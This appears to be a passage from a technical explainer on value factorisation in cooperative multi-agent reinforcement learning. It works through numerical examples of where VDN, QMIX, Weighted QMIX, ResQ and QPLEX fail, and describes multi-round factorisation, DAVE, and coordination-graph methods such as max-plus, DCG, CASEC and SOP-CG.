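Wang, Ren and colleagues built a task where this happens to VDN's sum. Two agents see the full state and choose between A and B. In state 1 every reward is 0 and the team stays there forever. In state 2 the team earns 1 if both play A and 0 otherwise. It moves to state 1 if both play B and otherwise stays in state 2. From state 2, the best policy is for both agents to always play A, which gives a discounted return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

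Suppose the learned value of state 2 is already correct at 10, and the data contain all four joint actions equally often. The targets and the best-fitting sum are then:

| State 2, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Both play A | One plays A | Both play B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Best sum | 12 | 7 | 2 |

The low target for (B, B) forces the sum to tilt, and the tilt raises (A, A) from 10 to 12. The next round computes its targets from 12, which is too high, and the fit raises the value again. If $V$ is the current value of state 2, one round gives

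$$V_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{5}{4}\gamma V$$

once the value of state 1 has decayed to zero. The discount shrinks an error by $\gamma$ and the fit stretches it by 5/4, so the value grows without limit whenever $\gamma > 4/5$. From $V = 0$ with $\gamma = 0.9$, it passes the correct 10 in the ninth round and 2,000 by the fiftieth. A smaller discount prevents the divergence but not the error. With $\gamma = 0.75$ the value settles at 12, although the true value is 4.

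The agents still choose correctly here, because each agent's utility for A exceeds its utility for B by $(1 + \gamma V)/2$, a gap that grows with $V$. The error would cause harm if an earlier step offered a choice between state 2 and something better, because the agents would greatly overvalue state 2. The values also diverged when Wang, Ren and colleagues trained the neural-network version of VDN on this task with fully random exploration.

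Less exploration fixes the problem in this task. If each agent plays B with probability $q$, the closed form gives

$$V_{\text{new}} = (1 - q^2) + \gamma(1 + q^2)\,V$$

Under $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, $q$ is $\varepsilon/2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value converges for any $\varepsilon$ below 2/3, and at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it converges to 10.2. With the more usual $\gamma = 0.99$, it converges only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.2.

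Wang, Ren and colleagues prove a general version. A fixed point is a set of values that a round of training leaves unchanged. If the agents collect new data in every round by acting $\varepsilon$-greedily on their current values, with $\varepsilon$ small enough, then they follow the optimal policy at one or more fixed points. To prove this, Wang, Ren and colleagues define a box around the true optimal values and show that a round keeps any values in the box inside it. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a fixed point in the box.

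The theorem assumes a single optimal policy, unlimited data, and observations that reveal the state. It also requires extremely little exploration. For eight agents with six actions each, the proof's bound on $\varepsilon$ is below one in a hundred billion, whereas training typically ends with $\varepsilon$ at 0.05. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, as the two-state task shows. More importantly, the theorem is local, so it gives no guarantee for agents that start out preferring the wrong actions, as they can in the 8, −12, 0 game.

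### The convergence theorem for IGM-complete mixers

Wang, Ren and colleagues prove that fitted Q-iteration over the class of all joint value functions that satisfy IGM converges to the optimal values from any starting point. For any targets, $Q_{tot}$ can equal them exactly, with each agent's utility set to 1 for its part of the best joint action and 0 for its other actions. These utilities satisfy IGM, so this $Q_{tot}$ is in the class. Each round is therefore the ordinary unrestricted update, which multiplies the largest error relative to the optimal values by at most $\gamma$.

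The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Every agent can work out the full state from its latest observation.
- Every joint action has a positive probability in the data. How often each one appears does not matter, and the agents need not have explored independently.
- Each round finds the exact minimum of the error over the whole class.

When several joint actions are equally good, the proof uses a fixed order to select one. In the left-or-right game, both agents might get a utility of 1 for left and 0 for right. They then both choose left, but their utilities do not reflect that (right, right) is just as good.

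To see whether the contrast between sums and IGM-complete mixers carries over to neural networks, Wang, Ren and colleagues trained VDN, QTRAN and QPLEX on fixed datasets from nine StarCraft maps. They produced each dataset by training a VDN team in the usual way and keeping all its experience from its first random moves onwards, 20,000 to 50,000 episodes per map. By the end of training, the teams won 62% to 99.6% of their battles. The researchers added the global state to every agent's observation to match the theorem's first assumption, and ran each method six times per map.

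QPLEX and QTRAN learned well from these datasets. VDN did poorly, even though the data came from VDN agents that had learned to win while generating it. This fits the theory that additive decomposition, unlike an IGM-complete class, depends on how the data are distributed. But we can't tell from win rates alone whether VDN's values diverged or merely fitted badly. QTRAN's good result is also hard to attribute to the theorem, because its losses enforce IGM only approximately.

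### Stable points

Tao and colleagues start from the observation that, in real training, the loss often depends on which joint action is currently greedy. Fitted Q-iteration leaves this out. Under $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, the greedy joint action appears most often in the data. Weighted QMIX uses it to set the weights in the loss. When the greedy joint action changes, the loss changes abruptly, and training begins to move the parameters in a different direction.

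They therefore ask whether training would keep each joint action greedy. They take the loss as it would be if that joint action were greedy, minimise it, and check which joint action the agents then prefer. If the agents still prefer the same one, it is a stable point. It is strongly stable if the agents prefer it at every minimum of the loss, and weakly stable if they prefer it at only some. Training is guaranteed to reach the best joint action only if that action is strongly stable and no other joint action is stable. None of the three methods they analysed meets these conditions.

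**Weighted QMIX.** A small game shows how the best joint action can be unstable whatever the weight $\alpha$:

| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the agents currently choose (A, A), so its error has weight 1 and all other errors have weight $\alpha$. If agent 1 keeps ranking A first, a monotonic mixer must value (A, B) at least as highly as (B, B). Their rewards are 0 and 3, so the weighted squared error is smallest when both are valued at 1.5, which gives $4.5\alpha$. If agent 1 ranks B first, the mixer must value (B, A) at least as highly as (A, A). It can give both a value just under 4, with an error of $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. This error is smaller for every positive $\alpha$, so agent 1 switches to B and the team earns 3.

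This does not contradict the proof that a small enough $\alpha$ makes $Q_{tot}$ largest at the best joint action. $Q_{tot}$ is largest at (A, A), but (B, A) ties with it, and agent 1's utility is higher for B, so the greedy joint action is (B, A). Training does not always settle afterwards. Once (B, A) is greedy, (A, A) keeps its full weight because its value is higher, and ranking B first now gives a loss of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.1$, ranking A first gives a loss of only 0.45, so agent 1 switches back and the cycle repeats. With $\alpha = 0.5$, agent 1 stays with B.

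**ResQ.** ResQ, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a correction to a monotonic mixer:

$$Q_{tot} = Q_{mon} + w_r\, Q_r, \qquad Q_r \le 0$$

Here $Q_{mon}$ is the monotonic part, and the agents act on its utilities. The switch $w_r$ is 0 for the current greedy joint action and 1 for all others. The correction can pull down any joint action that $Q_{mon}$ overrates, so ResQ can represent tables that QMIX cannot. Tao and colleagues illustrate its weakness with a variant of the familiar game, in which they raise two of the zeros:

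| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| B | −12 | 3 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose training has found the best joint action, (A, A). In one perfect fit, $Q_{mon}$ is 8 everywhere, the utilities rank A first, and the correction lowers the other eight entries to their true rewards. In another, $Q_{mon}$ is 9 at (B, C) and 8 everywhere else. The correction now subtracts 9 at (B, C), which gives the true reward of 0, and is unchanged elsewhere. The agents then choose (B, C) and earn nothing. Both fits have zero loss, so the loss does not keep the agents at (A, A).

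They will not stay at (B, C) either. Once (B, C) is greedy, the correction no longer applies to it, so $Q_{mon}$ must equal 0 there and be at least 8 at (A, A). Tao and colleagues prove that, in general, ResQ's only stable points are the best joint actions, and that these are only weakly stable. In their predator–prey experiments, ResQ's performance fluctuated a great deal.

QPLEX has the opposite problem, in that the best joint action is stable but others can be too. Take the original 8, −12, 0 game with all joint actions equally common in the data, and suppose both agents prefer B. QPLEX's formula then makes (B, B) the maximum of $Q_{tot}$. Its weights can fit every joint action whose reward lies below that maximum, so the only error comes from (B, B), whose reward is 0, and (A, A), whose reward is 8 but whose value cannot exceed that of (B, B). The total squared error is smallest when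 both have a value of 4, where it is 32.

The error at (A, A) should raise the agents' utilities for A. But its gradient is multiplied by QPLEX's weights for (A, A), and training has already driven those weights to zero to bring $Q_{tot}$ as close to 8 as the formula allows. The gradients on the utilities therefore vanish, which is the condition Tao and colleagues use for a stable point of QPLEX.

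### Why both results can hold

The two bodies of theory make different assumptions about how training minimises the error. In the 8, −12, 0 game, QPLEX's exact fit requires both agents to rank A first, while the fit in which they prefer B has an error of 32. Fitted Q-iteration compares all the utilities in the class, so it always picks the exact fit. Gradient descent adjusts the utilities it already has, and to move from the second fit to the exact one, both agents would have to change their rankings. If agent 1 switches first, the greedy joint action becomes (A, B), whose true reward is −12, and the error rises sharply.

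The convergence theorem does not cover Weighted QMIX or ResQ. Weighted QMIX's mixer is monotonic, so it is not IGM-complete. ResQ can match the targets perfectly and still violate IGM, as in the (B, C) fit, where the agents' greedy actions do not maximize the joint value.

The stable-point analysis of QPLEX also simplifies by letting gradients flow through the advantages. QPLEX's own training blocks these gradients, so each utility receives the shared error directly, as in VDN. At the compromise above, $Q_{tot}$ is 4 too low for (A, A) and 4 too high for (B, B). With the gradient blocked, both agents' utilities for A rise and their utilities for B fall, so training moves away from this point. That may be why QPLEX learned the game correctly when Wang, Ren and colleagues trained it, giving (A, A) a value of 7.98. Other stable points may remain even with the gradient blocked. In the experiments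 of Tao and colleagues, QPLEX agents learned to avoid capturing prey when the penalty for a failed attempt was large.

With QMIX, the outcome can also depend on the exploration schedule. Tao and colleagues used a predator–prey task much like the one in the SHAQ experiments, with a reward of 10 for a joint capture and a penalty for a lone attempt. They reduced the choice facing two predators next to a prey, each with six possible actions, to a one-step game with a penalty of 2. Never capturing is a stable point when $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, because joint captures almost never appear in the data. Capturing together is stable for every $\varepsilon$. The agents can therefore settle on either behavior, but they usually settle on not capturing because most joint actions do not involve a capture.

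Tao and colleagues checked this by having the agents explore for longer. When they kept $\varepsilon$ at 1, or lowered it over a million steps instead of 50,000, QMIX learned to capture prey at a penalty of 2 but still failed at a penalty of 5. The average payoffs in the one-step game are consistent with these results. When the teammate acts at random, attempting a capture earns 0 on average at the lower penalty, compared with −0.33 for any other action. At the higher penalty, attempting a capture earns −2.5 on average, compared with −0.83 for any other action.

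### Factorising in several rounds

Tao and colleagues conclude that it is nearly infeasible to make the best joint action the only stable point in a single pass. They instead propose multi-round value factorisation, in which the agents choose repeatedly within each time step and improve on their previous choice each time. The method combines a monotonic mixer with an unrestricted estimate $\hat{Q}$ of the joint value.

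In the first round, the monotonic mixer learns to match $\hat{Q}$ as usual. In round $k$, it learns how much each joint action improves on the previous round's greedy choice $\bar{\mathbf{a}}^{k-1}$, and every joint action that is no better counts as zero:

$$\text{target}_k(\mathbf{a}) = \max\big\{\hat{Q}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) - \hat{Q}(\mathbf{h}, \bar{\mathbf{a}}^{k-1}),\ 0\big\}$$

In the game with rewards 8, 5 and 3 on the diagonal, the best monotonic fit ranks (C, C) first, so the agents choose it in the first round and receive a reward of 5. The second round's target is 3 for (A, A) and 0 for the other eight joint actions. A monotonic mixer can fit that table exactly, and the agents switch to (A, A). In a third round every target would be 0, and the agents could choose any joint action. The method therefore stops when a round brings no improvement and keeps the previous choice.

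Clipping at zero makes this work. Tao and colleagues prove that, with little exploration, the best monotonic fit never has its maximum at a joint action with the lowest target. If it did, $Q_{tot}$ would be close to the target there, so it would undervalue every better joint action. Raising one of those to its target would reduce the error, so the fit would not be the best. Each round must therefore find a strictly better joint action than the last, and because there are finitely many, the agents eventually reach the best one.

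This proof requires the exact best monotonic fit, which gradient descent may not find. It also requires an accurate $\hat{Q}$ and exploration in which the whole team acts at random together with probability $\varepsilon$, instead of each agent doing so independently.

In practice, three rounds of factorisation were enough for most tasks. Tao and colleagues tested one-step games in which the team earns a positive reward only if all agents pick matching actions. With three agents and five actions, multi-round factorisation found the best joint action every time, while QMIX got close to the smallest positive reward. With five agents and eight actions, where only 8 of 32,768 joint actions earn a positive reward, it still did better than the other methods but often missed the best joint action. In predator–prey, all methods did well without a penalty, but of the main methods compared, only multi-round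 factorisation still learned to hunt at a penalty of 5. Without the clipping, it failed on the tasks with harsh penalties.

On StarCraft the gains were smaller. The method was among the best in six of the SMAC scenarios and among the worst in none, whereas QPLEX was among the best in one and among the worst in three. On SMACv2, it won about as often as QMIX. Tao and colleagues attribute this to StarCraft's rewards, which are nearly monotonic because one agent's mistake in a single step does the team little harm.

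The comparison with QMIX is not quite fair, because the method gives up decentralised execution. In every round after the first, each agent's network receives the joint action that the team preferred in the previous round, and the stopping test uses $\hat{Q}$, which takes every agent's history as input. Tao and colleagues describe the method as a form of multi-round communication and credit the small gain on StarCraft to this extra information.

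### When agents see only part of the state

Most of the theory above assumes that each agent can work out the state. When agents cannot, the mixer usually still has access to it. The published theory of QMIX and QPLEX uses the agents' histories, but the code gives the mixer the true state instead. *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this mismatch breaks the theory.

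A mixer that takes the state as input produces a value $Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})$. The agents don't know $s$, so IGM should apply to the average of this value over the states that are possible given their histories. QMIX meets this condition because its mixer increases with each utility in every state, so the same joint action maximises $Q_{tot}$ in every state and also maximises the average. A similar argument works for QPLEX, because an agent's best action has an advantage of 0 whatever the state is. Marchesini and colleagues conclude that the state adds no bias to either method.

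Their result is about IGM, though, and the state can still change which fit has the smallest error. Suppose an agent can bet on a coin it cannot see. Heads comes up 30% of the time and wins 10, tails loses 5, and not betting earns 0. Betting loses 0.5 on average, so the agent should not bet. If the agent ranks betting first, a mixer that is given the coin's side can match the rewards for heads exactly but must assign −2.5 to both actions for tails. If the agent ranks not betting first, the mixer is exact for tails but assigns 5 to both actions for heads. Weighted by how often each side comes up, the squared error is 8.75 for the first ranking and 15 for the second, so the best fit leads the agent to bet. A mixer that wasn't given the coin's side would fit the average rewards and lead the agent not to bet.

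QPLEX also loses its theoretical guarantee of IGM-completeness when its weights and biases depend on the state instead of the joint history. For a fixed state, the value part of its formula is a sum of one term per agent. Suppose each of two agents remembers a coin toss that the current state no longer records, and the highest joint value is 1 if the tosses match and 0 if they differ. A sum of one number per agent can't produce these values, for the same reason it can't fit the left-or-right game.

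Marchesini and colleagues propose DuelMIX, a mixer that also estimates a value from the joint history and so restores completeness. They report that it outperformed earlier methods on a lightweight version of the StarCraft tasks and on a box-pushing task. They also found that constant or random vectors sometimes worked as well as the state.

Weighted QMIX has no guarantee in this setting because its proofs assume full observability. Marchesini and colleagues could not extend their argument to Weighted QMIX, likely in part because its unrestricted critic can rank joint actions differently in different states.

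Each agent sees only part of the state, which causes a further loss that no choice of mixer input can remove, as when an agent must name a coin toss it cannot see. *Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Jin and Tang, 2022) calls IGM a lossy decomposition for this reason and argues that the loss accumulates. Each target contains the learned value of the next step, which already includes the loss from the step after it. If every step adds an error of $e$, the total can reach $e/(1-\gamma)$, or $100e$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

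To separate the two problems, Hong and colleagues first train expert agents that see the full state, using an ordinary IGM mixer, so this kind of loss never enters the targets. They then train learner agents, which see only their own observations, to imitate the experts. The learners choose the actions, and the experts label each situation with the action they would have taken. The loss now occurs only once, during imitation. In StarCraft tests with the agents' sight range set to zero, so that each agent knew only its own condition and available actions, the method improved QMIX, QPLEX and DMIX, another IGM method.

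The loss affects any agents that must act on partial information, so calling it a defect of IGM is a little harsh. Imitating a fully informed expert also has a weakness, because the agent learns how often the expert would take each action but not how much is at stake. If a coin landed heads 60% of the time, and a bet won 1 on heads and lost 100 on tails, an expert that could see the coin would bet only on heads. A learner copying the expert without seeing the coin would conclude that betting is usually right, and would lose 39.4 per bet on average.

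### Searching without IGM

Another option is to give up IGM altogether. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Self-Awareness Value Decomposition Framework without IGM for Cooperative MARL*, do this in a method called DAVE. The mixer has no sign constraints, so it can represent any joint value, but the agents' separate best actions no longer reveal its maximum. Each agent therefore has a second network, a policy that chooses its actions, and the policies learn by searching:

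1. The policies together sample $M$ joint actions.
2. The unrestricted $Q_{tot}$ scores all of them.
3. Each agent's policy learns, by ordinary supervised learning, to make its part of the highest-scoring joint action more likely.

The target for $Q_{tot}$ uses the average score of the sampled joint actions at the next step instead of the maximum, which would take too much computation to find. After training, each agent samples from its own policy, so execution remains decentralised.

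As $M$ grows, the best sample approaches the true maximum of $Q_{tot}$, provided the policies give every action some probability, but the computation grows too. In the 8, −12, 0 game, ten samples from uniform policies include (A, A) about 69% of the time. With eight agents and six actions each, a hundred samples from uniform policies have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of including any particular joint action, so the search has to rely on policies that are already close to the best joint action. If $Q_{tot}$ underestimates the value of the best joint action early on, the policies may stop sampling it, and the error then goes uncorrected.

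Xu and colleagues counter this by also sampling from reversed policies, which favour actions the agents currently consider unlikely. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, identifies the most unfamiliar of these joint actions, because it reconstructs rare inputs badly. The policies then learn to try that joint action more often, with a weight that declines during training. DAVE solves simple non-monotonic games and is competitive with IGM-based methods on StarCraft and simulated robots. Dropping IGM removes the limit on what the mixer can represent, but finding good joint actions becomes the difficulty.

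### Conditions for a faithful decomposition

The table lists what each method needs for the agents' separate choices to maximise the true joint value. Every method except multi-round factorisation also needs a task in which agents can pick the best joint action from their own histories. This excludes tasks where an agent must name the result of a coin toss that only a teammate saw.

| Method | Sufficient conditions | How it can fail |
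|---|---|---|
| Sum (VDN) | True joint values are sums, or training starts near a unique optimum with very little exploration | Values can diverge on broad data |
| Monotonic (QMIX) | The best monotonic fit ranks the best joint action first, and training reaches that fit | Gradient descent settles on a worse fit |
| Weighted QMIX | Accurate critic, small $\alpha$, full observability, and no tie for the highest $Q_{tot}$ | The best joint action is not stable |
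| ResQ | None known | Perfect fits exist in which the agents choose wrongly |
| IGM-complete (QPLEX, QFIX) | Every joint action in the data, full observability, and exact minimisation | Training stops at another stable point |
| Multi-round factorisation | Accurate $\hat{Q}$, exact monotonic fits, little exploration, enough rounds, and communication | Errors in $\hat{Q}$, or rewards too rare to find |
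| DAVE | Accurate unrestricted $Q_{tot}$, and samples that include the best joint action | The search never tries the best joint action |

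## Scoring pairs of actions on a coordination graph

DAVE drops IGM and looks for good joint actions by sampling them. A coordination graph also drops IGM but keeps the search manageable by restricting the joint value to a sum of terms that each involve at most two agents' actions. Agents that share a term exchange messages to work out which joint action has the highest total.

### Utilities on nodes, payoffs on edges

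Each agent is a node of the graph, and an edge joins two agents whose actions need to fit together. Every node has a utility, as in VDN. Every edge has a payoff function $f_{ij}$, which gives a score to each pair of actions that the two agents can take. Böhmer and colleagues add them up as

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} Q_i(h_i, a_i) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{edges } ij} f_{ij}(a_i, a_j \mid h_i, h_j)$$

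where $m$ is the number of edges and the second sum runs over all of them. The fractions keep the scale steady when the graph changes, and the worked examples below leave them out. Without edges only the utilities remain, which is VDN.

With two agents, one edge covers the whole joint action, so the sum can match any reward table, including the one for the 8, −12, 0 game. With eight agents and six actions each, a graph that joins every pair has 28 edges and needs 1,008 payoffs and 48 utilities, while a table of joint actions needs 1,679,616 values.

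Unlike in VDN, an agent's utility alone does not rank its actions, because the same $Q_{tot}$ can be divided between utilities and payoffs in different ways. If agent 1's utility for some action rises by 5 and every payoff for that action on one of its edges falls by 5, $Q_{tot}$ stays the same. An agent that acted only on its utility could therefore easily choose badly.

Guestrin and co-authors applied coordination graphs to reinforcement learning in 2002. In 2006, Kok and Vlassis learned the payoffs with Q-learning but stored them in tables, which limited the method to a few agents in small environments. Castellini, Oliehoek and co-authors replaced the tables with neural networks in 2019, though only for one-step games and with a separate function for every edge.

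### Finding the best joint action with max-plus

Suppose three agents form a line, 1–2–3, and each chooses 0 or 1. Agents 1 and 2 earn 10 if both choose 1, −2 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. Agents 2 and 3 earn 6 if agent 2 chooses 0 and agent 3 chooses 1, −2 if both choose 1, and 0 otherwise. The totals are:

| | Agent 3 plays 0 | Agent 3 plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 play (0, 0) | 0 | 6 |
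| Agents 1 and 2 play (0, 1) | −2 | −4 |
| Agents 1 and 2 play (1, 0) | −2 | 4 |
| Agents 1 and 2 play (1, 1) | 10 | 8 |

The best joint action is (1, 1, 0), which earns 10, but agents with additive utilities fitted under uniform exploration do not choose it. The team averages 0 when agent 1 plays 0 and 5 when it plays 1. The corresponding averages are 2 and 3 for agent 2, and 1.5 and 3.5 for agent 3. All three agents therefore choose 1, and the team earns 8. Agent 3 chooses wrongly because its averages include cases in which agent 2 plays 0, which agent 2 will not do after training.

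Max-plus, which some papers call max-sum, finds the best joint action by passing messages along the edges. Agent $i$ sends agent $j$ one number for each of $j$'s actions:

$$\mu_{i \to j}(a_j) = \max_{a_i} \Big[ Q_i(a_i) + f_{ij}(a_i, a_j) + \sum_{k \neq j} \mu_{k \to i}(a_i) \Big]$$

The last sum runs over agent $i$'s neighbours other than agent $j$. The message is the most that agent $i$'s side of the graph can contribute if agent $j$ takes action $a_j$. All messages start at zero, and in every pass the agents recompute them from those from the previous pass. Each agent then adds its incoming messages to its own utility and picks the action with the highest total. The utilities are zero in this example, so only the payoffs matter.

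| Message | First pass, for actions 0 and 1 | Second pass, for actions 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 to agent 2 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Agent 3 to agent 2 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Agent 2 to agent 1 | 0, 10 | 6, 10 |
| Agent 2 to agent 3 | 0, 6 | 10, 8 |

After the first pass, agent 3 knows only about its own edge. It sees 0 for playing 0 and 6 for playing 1, so it plays 1 and the team would earn 8, as with additive utilities. In the second pass, agent 2's message includes what it received from agent 1. If agent 3 plays 0, agent 2 can play 1 and collect the 10. If agent 3 plays 1, the best total is $10 - 2 = 8$. Agent 3 therefore switches to 0, agents 1 and 2 keep choosing 1, and the team earns 10. The final values are the true best totals for each of agent 3's choices.

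The agents could also choose one after another. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Tang and Jing, 2025) studies policies in which an agent sees some of the actions that earlier agents have chosen. On the line, agent 3 only needs to see agent 2's action, and agent 2 only needs to see agent 1's. Agent 3 plays the opposite of agent 2. Agent 2 then does best by copying agent 1. Copying earns 10 if agent 1 plays 1 and 6 if it plays 0, so agent 1 plays 1.

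Ding and colleagues prove that such rules reach the best joint action if each agent sees the actions of every earlier agent that shares an edge with it or with any later agent, and if no agent can improve its own rule for any actions it might see. On a ring, each agent needs to see the actions of the previous agent and the first one. On a graph that joins every pair, each agent needs to see the actions of all earlier agents, so the last agent has to wait for everyone else. The order of the agents affects how much they must see, and finding the best order is NP-complete.

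### The price of coordinating

Agents on a coordination graph have to communicate while they act. In the formula above, a payoff depends on both agents' histories, so before they can compute the messages, one must send the other a summary of what it has seen. The method can't be used where agents have no communication link. Böhmer and colleagues argue that many applications do have one, such as power grids and fleets of taxis, and that decentralised execution is often used to avoid the huge joint action space rather than because the task requires it.

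Communication also lets the agents solve tasks that no mixer can. If one agent sees a coin and the other must say which side is up, their shared payoff can depend on the coin, so the first agent's message gives the second the value of each answer.

Max-plus finds the best joint action on graphs without cycles, given enough passes and agents that break any ties for best in the same way. On graphs with cycles, it has no such guarantee. Suppose three agents form a triangle, each plays 0 or 1, and each pair earns 20 if its actions differ. Playing 0 earns agent 1 an extra 2, agent 2 an extra 3 and agent 3 an extra 4. The best joint action, in which agent 1 plays 1 and the others play 0, earns 47.

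Max-plus never finds the best joint action. All three agents prefer action 1 after the first pass and action 0 after the second, and they keep switching together. These joint actions earn 0 and 9 respectively. The switching happens because each agent's preference travels around the triangle and back to that agent, which counts it again as if it were a teammate's.

Böhmer and colleagues reduce the problem by subtracting the average from each message, which often makes the messages converge, and by scoring the joint action after every pass and keeping the best one. In the triangle this would return 9.

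No fast method can avoid such errors entirely. In *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) prove that when the graph joins every pair of agents, even finding a joint action within a factor of order $\log A / \sqrt{A}$ of the best is NP-hard, where $A$ is the number of actions. They also ran max-plus for 100 passes on random payoffs with three actions per agent and compared it with exhaustive search. Max-plus found the best joint action less often as the number of agents rose from 2 to 18. A wrong choice harms both behavior and learning, because the agents act on it and the training target uses its value.

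Leaving out edges makes the search easier but can leave an important interaction out of the model. If the line above had only the edge between agents 1 and 2, agent 3 would choose by its average and play 1, and the team would earn 8 again.

### Deep coordination graphs

Böhmer and colleagues scaled the idea up with deep coordination graphs (DCG). One recurrent network, shared by all agents, summarises each agent's history. One linear layer maps each summary to that agent's utilities, and another maps the summaries of two agents to their payoffs. All edges share the same payoff layer, so what it learns from one pair is available to every other pair. DCG computes each payoff with the two agents in both orders and averages the results, so their order does not matter. The model has one more linear layer than VDN and fewer parameters than QMIX.

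An edge between two agents with 13 actions each, typical of a StarCraft battle against eight enemies, has 169 payoffs. Training updates only the entry for the pair of actions that the agents took. The others stay unchanged for long stretches while the recurrent network beneath them keeps shifting. DCG can therefore build the payoff table from $K$ pairs of smaller functions:

$$f_{ij}(a_i, a_j) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{f}_k(a_i)\, \bar{f}_k(a_j)$$

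Both functions also depend on the two agents' histories. With $K = 1$, an edge needs 26 outputs instead of 169, and each update affects a whole row and column of the table, but the table is less flexible. In the line example, the payoffs of agents 1 and 2 need $K = 2$, because no single product gives 0 for (0, 0) and −2 for both mixed pairs.

Training is ordinary Q-learning on $Q_{tot}$. Max-plus picks the next joint action using the current network, the target network scores it, and no gradient flows through the messages. The error updates the utilities of the chosen actions and the payoffs of the chosen pairs. If agent 1 attacks while agent 2 waits and the reward is bad, the payoff for (attack, wait) falls. The payoff for (attack, attack) is a separate entry and does not change, although agent 1's utility for attacking also falls a little. VDN has no pair payoffs, so it can only adjust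 the utilities. A variant called DCG-S adds a term that depends only on the global state, so the agents do not need it to choose their actions.

### Hunting in pairs

The main experiment is a hunt like the one in the SHAQ tests, with eight agents, eight prey, a reward of 10 for a joint capture and a penalty $p$ for a lone attempt. Each agent sees a 5-by-5 window. Two agents that catch a prey leave the grid with it, so the team can make at most four captures and earn 40. The penalty can cause relative overgeneralisation, because agents often attempt captures alone while exploring.

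Without a penalty, VDN did as well as DCG with an edge between every pair. VDN became unreliable as the penalty grew, and it failed completely at $p = -1.5$ and below. At $p = -2$, QMIX, VDN and independent learners all ended with a return of 0, while DCG learned close to the best policy in every run. QTRAN and a coordination graph with separate parameters for every edge also learned to hunt but needed more experience than DCG. The second comparison shows how much DCG benefits from sharing parameters across edges. Low-rank payoffs made learning considerably faster.

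The agents in these runs went from fully random to 5% random actions within 50,000 steps. Tao and colleagues later got QMIX to hunt at a penalty of 2, on a similar task, by letting the agents explore for longer. The older methods' scores of zero are therefore results under one exploration schedule, and DCG's advantage is that it did not need longer exploration.

DCG was less reliable on sparse graphs. When Böhmer and colleagues connected the agents in a ring, a line, or a star around one agent, some runs with each graph came close to the best policy and others had a return of 0. They suggest that in the failed runs, the first captures happened between agents that shared no edge. The model could not represent the value of those agents catching prey together, so the agents stopped trying, and the pairs that did share an edge never learned that joint captures were rewarded.

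A second task tests the use of information instead of joint action. One agent can catch a prey alone, but a fair coin toss at every step decides whether the catch earns 1 or loses 1. An indicator in a random corner of the grid shows the result, and an agent can see it only from the nine positions closest to that corner. An agent acting alone can at best find the indicator, drive prey into that corner and catch them there.

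VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and independent learners did no better than this. With DCG, one agent can stand by the indicator while its neighbours in the graph hunt elsewhere, because each pair's payoff depends on both agents' observations. DCG with all edges came close to the best possible return. The ring, line and star graphs did worse but still beat all the methods whose agents act alone. DCG's agents could communicate and the others could not, so the result shows how much communication helps on this task, but not that DCG learns better from the same information.

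### Choosing the edges

Joining every pair worked best in these experiments, but it requires the most messages and makes the search hardest. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs*, choose a new set of edges at every step. Their method, CASEC, computes how much agent $j$'s choice can change the payoff:

$$\zeta_{ij} = \max_{a_i} \operatorname{Var}_{a_j}\big[f_{ij}(a_i, a_j)\big]$$

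The method keeps a fixed share of the edges, those with the highest scores, and runs max-plus on them. In the line example, when agent 1 plays 1, its payoff with agent 2 is 10 or −2, which gives a variance of 36. For the edge between agents 2 and 3, the largest variance is 9 from agent 2's side and 16 from agent 3's. Agents 1 and 3 share no payoff, so their variance is 0 and removing their edge does not change the total payoff. Wang, Zeng and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that two agents' greedy actions stay the same when the edge between them is removed, and the bound rises as the variance falls.

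High variance in a pair's payoffs does not always mean that the two agents need to coordinate. A payoff that depends only on agent $j$'s action can vary widely, but it belongs in agent $j$'s utility. CASEC adds a loss that penalises variance in the payoffs, which moves such value into the agents' individual utilities.

The scores depend on the accuracy of the payoffs, which are trained on targets that depend on the chosen graph. Errors can therefore compound, and training diverged on one StarCraft battle. To prevent this, CASEC builds its graphs from the target network, which changes more slowly, and describes each action by its predicted effects so that every update improves the estimates for all actions.

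Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected six classic coordination problems into a benchmark called MACO. In one of them, Sensor, 15 sensors on a 3-by-5 grid lose reward for each scan and earn reward only if several scan the same target. CASEC did better there with 10% of the edges than DCG did with all of them. Removing edges from the trained DCG model did not change its performance, so its payoffs had contributed nothing to the agents' choices. In Gather, where all five agents must go to the same place, CASEC needed 70% of the edges. DCG did better than CASEC on a third task, Hallway. The researchers tuned the share of edges separately for each task, and a user with a new problem would have to do the same.

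CASEC's graphs can still contain cycles. Yang and colleagues allow only graphs on which the search is exact. Their method, SOP-CG, either divides the agents into separate pairs or joins them all in a tree, which has $n - 1$ edges and no cycles. Neither can express much on its own, so SOP-CG picks a new graph at every step, as if the graph were one more agent's action:

1. For each allowed graph, find the joint action with the highest value on that graph.
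2. Choose the graph whose best joint action has the highest value.
3. Take that joint action.

When the graph only joins agents in pairs, a standard matching algorithm finds the best graph and actions exactly. For trees, SOP-CG adds edges greedily, so it may not find the best tree, but it does find the best actions on the tree it builds. Taking a maximum over graphs as well as actions makes the values too high, and training sometimes collapsed without a correction to the loss.

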